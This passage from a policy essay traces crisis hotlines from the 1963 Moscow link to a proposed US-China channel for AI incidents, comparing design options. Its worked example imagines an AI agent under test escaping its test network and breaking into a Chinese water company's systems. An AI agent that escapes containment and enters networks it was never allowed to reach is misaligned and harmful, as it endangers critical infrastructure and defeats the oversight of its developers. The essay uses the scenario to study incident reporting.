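The protocol against non-state actors, by contrast, could do a lot to control future releases, but China is unlikely to accept a general ban on publishing model weights, which would fall mainly on its own developers. It is more likely to accept a narrower rule requiring developers in both countries to test frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons, and to keep a model's weights private if it fails. Scher and colleagues list common standards of this kind among the steps the two governments could begin now.

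Such a rule would also be unusually easy to check, because a developer about to publish its weights has little left to hide. It could give them to a joint laboratory a few weeks early, and testers from both countries could run the same tests and compare results. Closed American models would need the same scrutiny for the deal to be fair, and their developers would lose more if the laboratory leaked their weights. The governments would also have to agree on what counts as failing the tests, and do so before a popular Chinese model was waiting for permission to launch.

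## What earlier crisis hotlines did, and when they failed

Rivals can agree on a hotline without accepting inspectors, registering equipment or limiting their weapons. The United States proposed a direct line to Moscow in December 1962, and the two governments signed an agreement just over six months later, while their other arms talks were stalled. It is harder to establish how much the line helped, and the American lines to Beijing have a worse record.

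### From Cuba to the agreement of 1963

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President Kennedy and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev negotiated mostly through their embassies. A letter Khrushchev sent on 26 October took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy. A second, tougher letter arrived before Kennedy had answered the first, and his advisers had to guess which one represented Moscow's position. The Soviet ambassador in Washington later recalled that a telegraph company's messenger collected the embassy's coded cables, and that the staff could only pray he didn't stop on the way. Khrushchev finally announced over Radio Moscow that he would withdraw the missiles, because diplomatic channels were too slow.

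The idea of a direct link dated back to at least 1958 (Miller, *Nuclear Hotlines*, 2020), but neither the Americans nor the Soviets had treated it as urgent. Two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans proposed it in a working paper on the risk of war by accident or miscalculation. The Soviets unexpectedly accepted on 5 April 1963, diplomats signed the agreement in Geneva on 20 June, and the line opened on 30 August.

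The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963), reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, required each government to keep its end of the line working and promptly deliver any message to its own leader. The line was for emergencies, but the text doesn't define an emergency. The United States had argued in its working paper that nobody needed to list the situations in advance, according to the State Department account in Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*.

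The hotline between Washington and Moscow began as a teleprinter link and was never the red telephone shown in films. Washington sent Moscow four teleprinters with the Latin alphabet and received four with the Cyrillic one, so that each side could write in its own language. The main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio link through Tangier. Each government prepared the coding tapes for its own messages and gave copies to the other's embassy in its capital, which sent them home to the receiving terminal. Neither had to show the other how it encrypted its other secret traffic.

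Text was slower than speech, and the designers wanted that. A leader on the telephone has to answer at once, through an interpreter, and may reveal more by his tone than he intends. With a written message, he can consult his advisers before replying, translators can check doubtful words, and both sides have the same record afterwards.

### How a message travelled

The Department of Defense's *Communications Between the US and USSR In Time of Crisis* (1977), a secret paper, later declassified, sets out the American procedure. Only the president could approve a message, either directly or through the secretary of state, the secretary of defence or the national security adviser. The White House sent the text to the Pentagon, where the duty officer called back to confirm that it was genuine and that the president had approved it. Operators could then get two or three urgent sentences to Moscow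 within five minutes. Translating an incoming message took about ten minutes. The Americans did not know how a message got from the Moscow terminal to Leonid Brezhnev, then the Soviet leader, but they believed from experience that delivery was extremely fast.

Operators tested the line around the clock, often by sending passages from literature. The cable was vulnerable to damage, and a Finnish farmer ploughed through it in 1965. The Pentagon had a second terminal in Maryland, which its staff tested monthly, and the White House had a third. The two governments agreed in 1971 to add satellite circuits, which officially entered service in 1978. Fax machines were added by 1986. Aerospace Corporation's *Agreement to Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* (1984) explains that fax would let leaders exchange maps and charts as well as words. Email was added in 2008.

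There is a good record of how fast the line was in a real crisis. On 10 June 1967, the last day of the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, and President Johnson exchanged several messages within a few hours. The Office of the Historian's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* gives the times in Washington:

| Kosygin's message left Moscow | Johnson received it | Johnson approved his next message | It left Washington |
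|---|---|---|---|
| 8:48 | 9:05 | 9:30 | 9:39 |
| 9:44 | 10:05 | 10:50 | 10:58 |
| 11:31 | 11:43 | 11:54 | 11:58 |

Kosygin's messages took 12 to 21 minutes to reach President Johnson, including translation. In the first two exchanges, Johnson spent longer deciding what to write back than the message had taken to reach him, so a faster line would have saved little time.

### What the leaders used it for

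Before the 1967 war, the American and Soviet governments had used the hotline only for tests and New Year greetings, according to The Liberty Incident's *Hot Line*. When Kosygin's first message arrived on 5 June, the American terminal was in the Pentagon, and Defence Secretary Robert McNamara had to have the line extended to the White House. Kosygin called for an immediate end to the fighting and asked Johnson to press Israel. Johnson replied about an hour later that he would use all his influence. By 10 June they had exchanged 20 messages, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*.

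The most useful hotline message of the 1967 Six-Day War probably concerned the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship that Israeli forces attacked on 8 June, killing 34 of its crew. American carrier aircraft took off to help, and the Soviet navy was nearby. Johnson told Kosygin where the aircraft were going and why. The hotline was meant to prevent the Soviets from misreading this kind of military movement, although nobody knows how they would have reacted without the message.

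Two days later Kosygin used the line to make a threat. He wrote that if Israel did not stop within hours, the Soviet Union might act by itself, and a clash with the Americans could "lead to a grave catastrophe". Johnson sent the US Sixth Fleet closer to Syria. The crisis passed that day, partly because Israel had finished capturing the Golan Heights and was ready to stop. Miller concludes that the line made the crisis worse at this point. That judgment seems a little harsh, because Kosygin could have sent the same threat through his ambassador, and Johnson was better off hearing it before Soviet forces moved.

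During the war between India and Pakistan in December 1971, President Nixon used the hotline to warn Moscow that time was short "to avoid consequences neither of us want". Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, later wrote that the purpose was "to keep up the pressure". India stopped fighting a few days after the message, having won in the east, and it is unclear whether the message contributed.

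The State Department account also lists the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973. But the gravest Soviet message of that war came by ordinary telephone rather than over the hotline. The Soviet ambassador read Kissinger a warning from Brezhnev that he might send troops to Egypt unilaterally, and the Americans put their forces on a higher nuclear alert. In 1979 President Carter used the hotline to protest against the invasion of Afghanistan, in what he called the toughest message of his presidency, but Soviet troops stayed for nine years.

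Most of these messages were about other countries' wars, not the accidents and false alarms that had worried planners in 1962. In November 1983, some Soviet officials feared that a NATO exercise called Able Archer was cover for a real attack, but neither side is known to have sent a hotline message about it.

### Codes for accidents and rules for ships

On 30 September 1971 the two governments signed a separate agreement on nuclear accidents. Each promised to tell the other immediately about an unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion, or about unidentified objects on its missile-warning systems, if either event could create a risk of war. They also agreed to announce certain missile tests in advance. The hotline was the natural way to send urgent notices, but even a short message took several minutes to send, plus time to translate.

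In 1976 they agreed on a set of codes to save that time. An operator could send one word and a number, and the other side already had the full text in its files:

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ATOM 111 | An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident may have set off a nuclear weapon |
| ATOM 222 | Our warning systems have detected unidentified objects |
| ATOM 333 | Something is interfering with our warning systems or their communications |
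| ATOM 444 | A missile of ours without a nuclear warhead has gone off course |
| ATOM 555 | We have detected an unexplained nuclear incident and want you to explain it |
| ATOM 666 | An unexplained nuclear incident has happened, and we don't want you to misread our actions |

The second, third and fifth codes required the recipient to urgently send any relevant information it had. For the other codes, the recipient could decide what was necessary. Diplomats had already agreed on the wording of the codes, so a frightened official did not have to draft an admission.

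An American false alarm shows how little time there might be to send a message. At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon told Colonel William Odom, an aide to the national security adviser, that a warning system had detected a missile launch from a submarine off Oregon. Odom wondered afterwards how he would have used "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). An ordinary message would have reached Moscow at about the time a real missile landed. A coded one might have been quick enough if the president had approved it at once.

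The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 set rules for American and Soviet warships, which had been shadowing each other at close range. In 1967 an American destroyer had collided with Soviet ships on two successive days. Under the agreement, commanders had to keep clear of each other's formations, use agreed signals, and not practise attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships. Naval officers met every year to review complaints. Collisions became rarer but did not stop, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea. The annual meetings continued through most of the worst years of US-Soviet relations in the 1980s, perhaps because they were routine and politicians mostly left them to the admirals.

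In 1987 the two countries also agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in the State Department and one in the Soviet defence ministry. Their staff work day and night and mostly exchange routine notices, such as the date of a missile test or the movement of a bomber. Under New START, the nuclear arms treaty that took effect in 2011, the centres exchanged more than 25,000 notices in twelve years. From 2013 they also had a channel for cyber incidents, which the Obama administration reportedly used in October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the presidential election.

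This routine traffic keeps the equipment working and gives staff on both sides regular practice. The treaty notices continued for a year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia stopped them in 2023 but promised to keep announcing ballistic missile launches under an older agreement.

### American calls to Beijing

The United States and China set up their first crisis line much later. In January 1998 they signed an agreement for military officers to meet and discuss safety at sea, but it lacked detailed rules for ships like those of 1972. In April they announced a secure telephone link between the presidents. They added a defence telephone link in 2008 and video in 2015. They also have narrower lines, including a police hotline on cybercrime and one for warnings about satellite collisions.

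Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, argue that Beijing rarely uses these lines when a crisis comes. Their cases involve quite different kinds of call:

| Crisis | Attempted contact | Route | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999, American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | President Clinton to President Jiang | Leaders' call, line not specified | Jiang refused for several days |
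| 2001, mid-air collision near Hainan | US ambassador to China's foreign ministry | Ambassador's call | Answer after 12 hours |
| 2016, Chinese seizure of an American underwater drone | US Navy to the Chinese ship | Ship's radio | Acknowledged, then ignored |
| 2020, Chinese fear of an American attack | General Milley to his counterpart | Defence telephone link | Got through |
| 2022, Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | Defence Secretary Austin and Milley to their counterparts | Not specified | No contact |
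| 2023, American shooting-down of a Chinese balloon | Austin to the Chinese defence minister | Defence telephone link | Refused |

The April 2001 collision is the case people most often get wrong. A Chinese fighter hit an American surveillance plane, the Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on Hainan, where China held them for eleven days. Some accounts say the White House repeatedly tried the presidential hotline and got no answer, but Freeman and McFarland describe only a call from the ambassador in Beijing, Joseph Prueher. Richard Armitage, then Deputy Secretary of State, complained that it was "sometimes hard to get the Chinese to answer the phone", but the quote doesn't make clear which phone he meant. The defence link had not yet been built, so it could not have failed.

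In the balloon case, the line worked. The Pentagon asked for a secure call just after the United States shot down the balloon on 4 February 2023, and Beijing declined because, its defence ministry said, Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere". Better equipment would have made no difference, because Beijing had refused the call, not missed it. The two governments still had some contact, and their top diplomats met in Munich two weeks later.

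The successful call came on 30 October 2020, when American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared an attack before the US presidential election. Milley, the most senior American officer, assured his Chinese counterpart that none was coming. He called again in January 2021, after the riot at the US Capitol. When a book later described the calls as secret, he told the Senate that he had coordinated them with the defence secretary's office. Freeman and McFarland give some of the credit for the first call to retired officials and scholars, who had passed Chinese worries to the Pentagon through unofficial meetings, so Milley knew what he needed to explain before he called.

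### Why Beijing may not answer

Chinese officials are said to see a hotline as a seatbelt for a speeding driver. In Beijing's view, the United States would take more risks with the ships and aircraft it operates close to China if it could rely on a phone call to resolve any accident. Agreeing on rules for these encounters would also make the patrols look normal, and Beijing wants them to stop.

The first part of the argument depends on numbers that nobody has. If there are ten dangerous encounters a year, each with a 1 per cent chance of leading to shooting, and a hotline halves that chance, the Americans would have to double the number of encounters to cancel the benefit. American surveillance flights off China's coast began decades before the first US-China hotline, so the line seems unlikely to have had so large an effect. Washington says its ships and aircraft are in international waters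 and airspace, and that it will keep sending them there with or without a hotline. In either case, a pilot who misjudges a distance endangers both countries.

Refusing a call can also be useful to Beijing, because it is an easy way to show anger and leaves the other side worrying about what comes next. Freeman and McFarland write that Chinese strategists treat crises partly as opportunities to show resolve and gain leverage. A quick, reassuring conversation would waste that opportunity. It may be significant that China accepted a call in 2020, when it feared an American attack, but refused one in 2023, when it was the aggrieved party and apparently expected no attack.

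A less calculating explanation is that no one may be able to answer. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told Mishra (2024), in the interview *China*, that a communications office in the leadership compound receives defence messages and decides which military body should get them. Lower-level officials can get into trouble for dealing with a foreign government on their own, so they wait for the leaders to settle on a position, which can take days. From Washington, this delay looks like a deliberate snub. Kurt Campbell, President Biden's adviser on Asia, complained that past hotlines had "just rung, kind of endlessly in empty rooms".

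Silence is risky for China too if an American commander has to act before the leaders in Beijing finish their discussion. Freeman and McFarland mention a modest remedy from the risk researcher Christian Ruhl, a text line that lets the recipient acknowledge a message without formally replying. A junior officer could then at least let Washington know that someone had read the warning. Freeman and McFarland also suggest quiet, regular meetings, like the ambassadors' talks that the two countries held from the 1950s even though neither recognised the other.

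### A line for every nuclear state

The nine countries with nuclear weapons form 36 pairs, and many of those pairs have no hotline. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, promotes a shared system called CATALINK that would let nuclear-armed states exchange secure messages, beginning with the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Each country would need one connection instead of eight, and three governments in a crisis would not need a chain of two-way calls.

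CATALINK's designers also want it to keep working when ordinary networks fail, which is a weakness of the older lines. A Harvard group warned in 1983 that the Moscow hotline might not survive any but the smallest nuclear exchange, and the defence scholar Desmond Ball reached a similar conclusion in 1991. Miller notes that the line could fail just when two governments most needed it to stop a war.

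But equipment was not the reason Beijing didn't take Austin's call. Zhao says China prefers private two-way channels for serious messages and uses multilateral meetings mainly for publicity. He does think that widely supported international norms influence Chinese policy, so China might eventually join a system that many other countries had joined. Countries that have a hotline also don't always use it when they have something to explain. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a missile that landed in Pakistan. The two countries had hotlines, but India reportedly did not use them to warn Pakistan, and it publicly acknowledged the accident only two days later.

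### Do hotlines prevent wars?

The United States and the Soviet Union did not go to war before or after their hotline was set up in 1963. If the chance of war in each serious crisis were 2 per cent without a hotline and 1 per cent with one, the chance of getting through ten crises without war would be 82 per cent without the hotline and 90 per cent with it. Decades of peace would therefore be almost as likely if the hotline had no effect as if it halved the risk in every crisis.

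The comparison is also unfair in ways that are hard to correct, because leaders who are anxious to avoid a war are more likely both to build a hotline and to back down. A crisis might therefore have ended peacefully without the hotline. Leaders also had other ways to talk. On the first morning of the 1967 war, Secretary of State Dean Rusk wrote to the Soviet foreign minister two and a half hours before Kosygin's message arrived. The American and Soviet ambassadors at the United Nations then worked out the ceasefire resolution together, as Johnson acknowledged in a hotline message, *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*.

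Secrecy makes the record less reliable. By 1977 American presidents had released information about only the 1967 messages, and the 1976 codes were apparently secret until 2013. Early accounts can also mislead. In 1968 *Reader's Digest* reported that the two leaders had used the line five times during the war and that Moscow had indicated it was ready to risk nuclear war, according to JTA's *'Reader's Digest' Reports Kosygin Hot Line Pressure on LBJ During Six-Day War* (1968). The official record has 20 messages, and Kosygin's threat did not mention nuclear weapons. A call that settled a problem may never be disclosed, whereas American officials complain publicly when China refuses a call.

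The evidence against the Chinese lines is also weaker than it first appears. Of the six cases in the table, only two clearly involved the defence telephone link, and one of those calls got through. The other four can't show how often a particular line fails, but they suggest that Beijing often avoids quick contact in a crisis, by any route, and that an American president would be unwise to count on an answer.

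The best evidence concerns speed. A message that took half a day in 1962 took about a quarter of an hour in 1967, and President Johnson could explain his aircraft's movements while they were still in the air. A hotline also costs so little compared with a war that it would be worth having even if it only very rarely prevented one. Researchers could learn more by running simulated crises and giving a randomly chosen half of the teams a direct line to the other side. The players would not face a real risk of war, but the simulations would provide a comparison between crises with and without a hotline, which is now missing.

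## The United States–China AI incident channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to add a line for AI incidents to their existing crisis links. They had discussed AI on and off for more than two years, mostly in general terms. Each government's announcement described the channel in a single sentence, so most of the detail about how it might work comes from outside researchers.

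### From Geneva to Washington

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to expert talks on AI in November 2023, and the first round took place in Geneva in May 2024. The delegations were badly matched, and there was apparently no second round while Biden was in office. When the two presidents met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement required little of either government, since neither had shown any wish to let a machine make that decision, and it did not set up an office or a hotline.

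President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 restarted the talks. According to South China Morning Post (2026), China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the presidents had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and that their governments would begin a formal dialogue. Bessent expected talks on his protocol against non-state actors to start within four to eight weeks. Xi wanted both countries to make good use of their diplomatic and military communication channels. Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* cautiously interprets this as a sign that Beijing's attitude to such channels may be improving. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists were less sure what the new channels would achieve.

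The incident channel first came up publicly on 20 September, when Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. A day later, Stanciuc reported that Beijing had not said whether it would accept, but by the end of that week it had accepted. The Moscow hotline took about six months from proposal to signature, so either officials had prepared the new channel beforehand or China saw very little in it to object to.

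Bessent kept chip export controls out of the New York talks. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, had recommended starting with Cold War-style safety measures partly because they avoid that subject. Safety talks and export controls may be hard to keep separate, since Beijing now also defends such controls on safety grounds. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), two Chinese ministries have proposed controlling exports of 23 AI-related technologies, citing the risk that AI could escape control or spread improperly.

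### Two versions of the September agreement

The two governments published their accounts of the Washington summit within a day of each other, in The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The passages on AI are nearly identical, but a few words differ:

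| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | "established" | "agree on the establishment of" |
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
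| Status of the channel | "agreed to establish" | "agree to establish" |
| What the channel is for | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

The dialogue already exists in the American version, but the two sides agree to create it in the Chinese one. Both versions refer to the "next" exchange, so both governments evidently count some earlier talks as part of the dialogue. "By November" would have allowed a meeting in October, while "in November" suggests a link to the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. These details of wording matter little now that November has passed.

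The sentences on the channel match except for the name of the technology. Both are promises to set up a channel, with no date given. They are much less detailed than the 1963 Moscow hotline memorandum, which listed the circuits and equipment.

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), but the Chinese text doesn't mention this agreement. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reported that China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording" and suggested further discussion. Trump applies the name to all AI, so for now the two texts seem to cover the same things. But many researchers use "superintelligence" only for systems far more capable than people, and an official who didn't want to report a break-in by an ordinary AI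 agent could claim it wasn't an "SI incident". The operating rules should state that "super intelligence" and "AI" mean the same thing.

The Chinese text adds, below its eight numbered points, that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also treats the memorandum as separate from the AI channel. If an AI-controlled drone strayed towards a Chinese ship, an American officer would therefore need to know which of the two unfinished arrangements to use.

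### What the presidents added in Shenzhen

Bessent described the dialogue more fully in a New York speech on 10 November. He said it should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In EconoTimes' summary of the speech, either government could use the channel to report a serious incident involving its own models. That would cover a stolen American model, but it might not cover a dangerous flaw that American researchers found in a Chinese open-weight model, even though Beijing would surely want to know about it.

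The presidents met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese account did not address the new American chip rule. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two sides agreed in principle to "explore" a notification mechanism, which is weaker than the September promise to establish one. The weaker wording may be the newspaper's own, but it was still unclear what the mechanism would cover and how it would work.

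Washington's version came mostly from remarks to reporters. The Straits Times noted just after the meeting that the United States had yet to publish its own account. On 20 November, Bessent told the American broadcaster CNBC that both leaders wanted humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, AsiaOne reported. This covers far more decisions than the 2024 nuclear statement but is vaguer, since even an officer who approves a computer's list of targets without reading it would count as involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions stay with humans, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's advice.

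On the same day, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, though in September he had been reluctant to add any. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what the guardrails would contain or when officials would negotiate them. At the same press conference he said "Whoever wins SI wins", as quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). The two remarks are compatible, since rivals can still agree on safety rules, but neither gives officials much help in writing procedures.

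Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, an obvious time to publish operating rules. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that a key measure of success would be whether the leaders' earlier agreements became working arrangements.

### What the governments left open

By late November, the two governments had not published enough detail for anyone outside the talks to use the channel. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the text would define an incident and who would be at each end of the channel. His possible examples of incidents were a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion and a market crash. A government relying only on the September sentence could include or exclude any of them.

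The texts do not specify an office or its hours. Beijing is 13 hours ahead of Washington in winter, so office hours in the two capitals never overlap. If Washington sent a warning at 5 p.m. on a Friday to a Beijing office that kept normal hours, nobody would read it for 51 hours. The channel therefore needs staff at both ends day and night. Each end also needs an engineer on call, because a diplomat can't judge how serious an incident is from a list of internet addresses.

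The governments have not said whether messages will be spoken or written, or what they must contain. Written messages are better for most AI incidents, since an address with one wrong character is useless.

Companies' role is just as uncertain. An AI developer will usually know about an incident before its government does, and Triolo told VOA that each country would first need a domestic system requiring major companies to report serious incidents. Without one, US officials might not know about an incident they should report through the channel until a journalist asked about it.

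Confidentiality may be the hardest gap to fill. Beijing would want to know whether Washington could publish a Chinese notice, pass it to Japan or use it to justify sanctions. A workable rule would be a form of originator control that lets the recipient share technical details with victims at once but requires the sender's consent for any other use or disclosure.

### Three designs

Ruhl proposes an AI version of the 1971 American–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents, with messages sent over a new line or the existing ones. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy has produced two other proposals. Elmgren and Koh propose a voluntary civilian channel for urgent technical notices. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, recommends standing talks modelled on the maritime safety talks that the American and Chinese militaries began under their 1998 agreement.

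| | Ruhl | Elmgren and Koh | Godek and Elmgren |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main element | An agreement to report AI incidents | A line for urgent notices | Regular meetings |
| Commitment | Could include duties to announce some activities in advance | Voluntary | Agreed definitions and notification procedures |
| Military AI | Included | Civilian agencies run the line | Partly in the talks, partly in existing defence channels |

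Ruhl's agreement is the most ambitious because it could also require each country to announce major training runs and new military AI systems. This requirement is modeled on the 1971 duty to announce certain missile tests. The Soviet Union could check those announcements by watching the missiles fly, but China would have no easy way to check an announcement about a training run. Ruhl pointed out in 2024 that American companies already had to report such runs to their own government. In January 2025, Trump revoked the order that required this, so the US government might now have to ask companies for the information before it could share it with China.

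Using the existing lines would save time and money, but Elmgren and Koh report that the defence telephone link needs 48 hours' notice to arrange a call. That is too slow for software that is already spreading. The people who run the existing lines also lack the expertise to explain an AI incident, and Beijing has tended to stop using military links during political disputes.

Elmgren and Koh keep their channel narrow to avoid these problems. It would carry facts about malfunctions, thefts by third parties, misuse by non-state actors and cross-border accidents. It would exclude intelligence and attribution, and the governments would handle clearly hostile state acts outside the channel. The drawback is that a government could stay silent without breaking any promise, but a binding duty would be hard to enforce because neither government could easily prove that the other had known about an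 incident.

The talks that Godek and Elmgren propose would do more of the preparation. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that included technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists. They would agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, write the notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. Officials who had met several times would probably understand each other better during a crisis.

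Talks are also easy to cancel. China called off the maritime talks in August 2022 over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024. Godek and Elmgren argue that such mechanisms can last if meetings are regular, the subject stays narrow and both sides find them useful. That may be true over decades, but if an AI channel closed for twenty months, several generations of models would come out before it reopened. The two governments could use both of the institute's designs and agree in writing that cancelling the talks would not close the line.

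### Who would answer

Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department host the American end, with support from CAISI, the government's AI testing institute. The department already runs one end of the nuclear notification link with Russia, and CAISI knows the main developers. A joint centre could have a director from the department and a deputy from CAISI. However, the executive order of June 2026 moved much of the responsibility for advanced AI to the Treasury and two security agencies. These agencies may have the best information, but Chinese officials would be careful about what they put in a message if the line ended at the National Security Agency, a spy agency. The State Department would be a better host, provided the other agencies had to answer its questions quickly.

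China's foreign ministry is the natural counterpart. Sun Xiaobo, who heads its arms control department, also coordinates its work on AI and has co-chaired AI talks with Britain. But the ministry lacks technical staff, so Elmgren and Koh would pair it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator, or let the regulator lead. The regulator assesses models before release and is close to the senior leadership. It could pass a notice to engineers without waiting for politicians to decide what it meant, which would remove one likely reason earlier American calls went unanswered. The regulator is formally both a state body and a Communist Party body, and Elmgren and Koh think it should take part only as a state body.

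Whichever offices the governments choose, they should test the line often. If a fault developed about once a year and went unnoticed until the next test, the line would be dead for an average of about fifteen days a year with monthly tests, or twelve hours with daily tests. Some tests should include an invented incident, clearly marked as an exercise, to find out whether the duty officer can reach an engineer at night. Elmgren and Koh also want regular non-emergency exchanges, which would make receiving a message less alarming.

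### One notification from start to finish

At 2.10 a.m. on a Tuesday in January (3.10 p.m. in Beijing), an American company discovers that an AI agent it was testing has escaped its test network and got into a Chinese water company's computers. Engineers stop the agent within four minutes, but they can't tell whether it left any software behind. The company rings the State Department's duty officer at 2.25.

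The duty officer wakes an engineer at CAISI. Together they check the company's logs and confirm which network the agent entered, when, and from which addresses. They don't try to find out why it escaped, which could take weeks. A senior official on call approves the notice, and it leaves at 3.10 a.m., an hour after the discovery. The notice is in both languages and follows an agreed form:

| Field | Content |
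|---|---|
| Status | Real incident, first report |
| What happened | An AI agent on test at an American company entered a Chinese water company's network without permission |
| First known access | 12.40 p.m., Beijing time |
| Current state | Engineers stopped the agent at 3.14 p.m. It may have left software behind |
| How to find it | Three internet addresses, one account name and two file fingerprints |
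| Not yet known | Whether the agent reached the pump controls or any other network |
| Request | Please close the account and tell us if the activity continues |
| Next update | 6 p.m., Beijing time |

The notice does not name the developer or the model, or explain how the agent escaped. The officer in Beijing acknowledges it at 4.14 p.m. The reply contains only the notice's number and the time, and the officer can send it without a superior's approval.

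An engineer at the Chinese regulator rings the water company, whose staff close the account at 4.45 p.m. and then find activity from a fourth address. At 5.40 p.m. Beijing replies that the pumps are working normally, gives the new address and asks whether it also belongs to the agent. The American company finds the address in its logs, and Washington confirms this in its 6 p.m. update.

In this invented case, 95 minutes pass between the discovery and the closing of the account, and Washington sends the notice only after the first 60. A faster line would save almost no time. The two governments would gain more by requiring companies to call at once and letting a fairly junior official approve the first report.

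The same notice would be much harder to handle if the water company had already spotted the agent and Chinese commanders suspected an attack. The regulator would then have to get the message to the armed forces before they responded. Sisson told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders. The operating rules should name the officials who decide whether to alert them, because a regulator's night staff can't be expected to work that out during an incident.

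Excluding attribution works well when Washington admits that the agent was American and accuses nobody. The case is harder when Beijing most wants to know whether the American government sent the agent. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, wrote that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The channel should therefore let a government say "we did not order this" about its own country's systems, while still barring accusations against the other side or a third country.

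### Is such a line worth having?

Many people will dismiss the channel as a symbol, and for now they are largely right. The presidents announced it without giving it an office or a date, and KJZZ described the results of Trump's November trip as agreements to keep talking rather than concrete changes. But VOA reported that McGuire told a panel in Washington the September results may already be close to the most the current relationship can bear, and Chan considers any AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. If they are right, the realistic alternative to a modest channel is none at all, and a modest one would require little of either government. The two governments could fairly easily show that the channel is more than a symbol by naming the offices and announcing the first test message, neither of which would reveal a secret.

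China might also demand something in return for taking part, as Elmgren and Koh say it has done with earlier arrangements. They reply that neither side can use the channel as a bargaining chip if both think they need it, and they see signs that both do. China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and Xi has recently singled out "technological loss of control" as a concern. Anthropic's Mythos model prompted a similar shift in Washington. These signs show that each government fears AI accidents, but not that each wants to hear about them from the other. A notice's main purpose is to stop Chinese officials from misreading an American accident, so Washington benefits from sending one even if Beijing never does. That may be a better protection against Chinese demands, because it lets Washington refuse to make concessions in return for China's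 participation.

A warning can also reveal a weakness. In the example, Beijing learns that an American developer lost control of an agent, and Washington learns that a Chinese water company had poor security. The form limits the damage because it covers effects and addresses rather than causes, and the victim could probably discover much of this alone. Disclosure harms the sender most when the other side has noticed nothing, so the sender will be tempted to clean up and say nothing. The best reason to send the notice anyway is that silence will look like guilt if investigators later find traces of the incident.

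The most difficult objection is that a government could attack on purpose and then report an accident. How much this matters can be worked out roughly. Suppose Chinese officials find an American agent in a power company's network and put the chance of a deliberate attack at 30 per cent. They think Washington would send a notice 80 per cent of the time after a real accident, and a false one 40 per cent of the time after an attack. When a notice arrives:

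Chance of a deliberate attack = (0.3 × 0.4) ÷ (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 18 per cent

The notice has made Chinese officials less suspicious but not trusting, which seems about right. It would be more convincing if it had to include details that let the victim shut the agent out, because an attacker who sent them would end its own operation. If this requirement cut the chance of a false notice from 40 per cent to 10, the remaining suspicion would fall to about 5 per cent. But if attackers sent notices as readily as honest governments did, suspicion would stay at 30 per cent, where it was before the notice.

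Attackers could still sacrifice one agent to distract from another, so the recipient should use the addresses and keep looking elsewhere. It also does not have to tell the sender everything it finds, since a false notice might be an attempt to learn how good its defences are.

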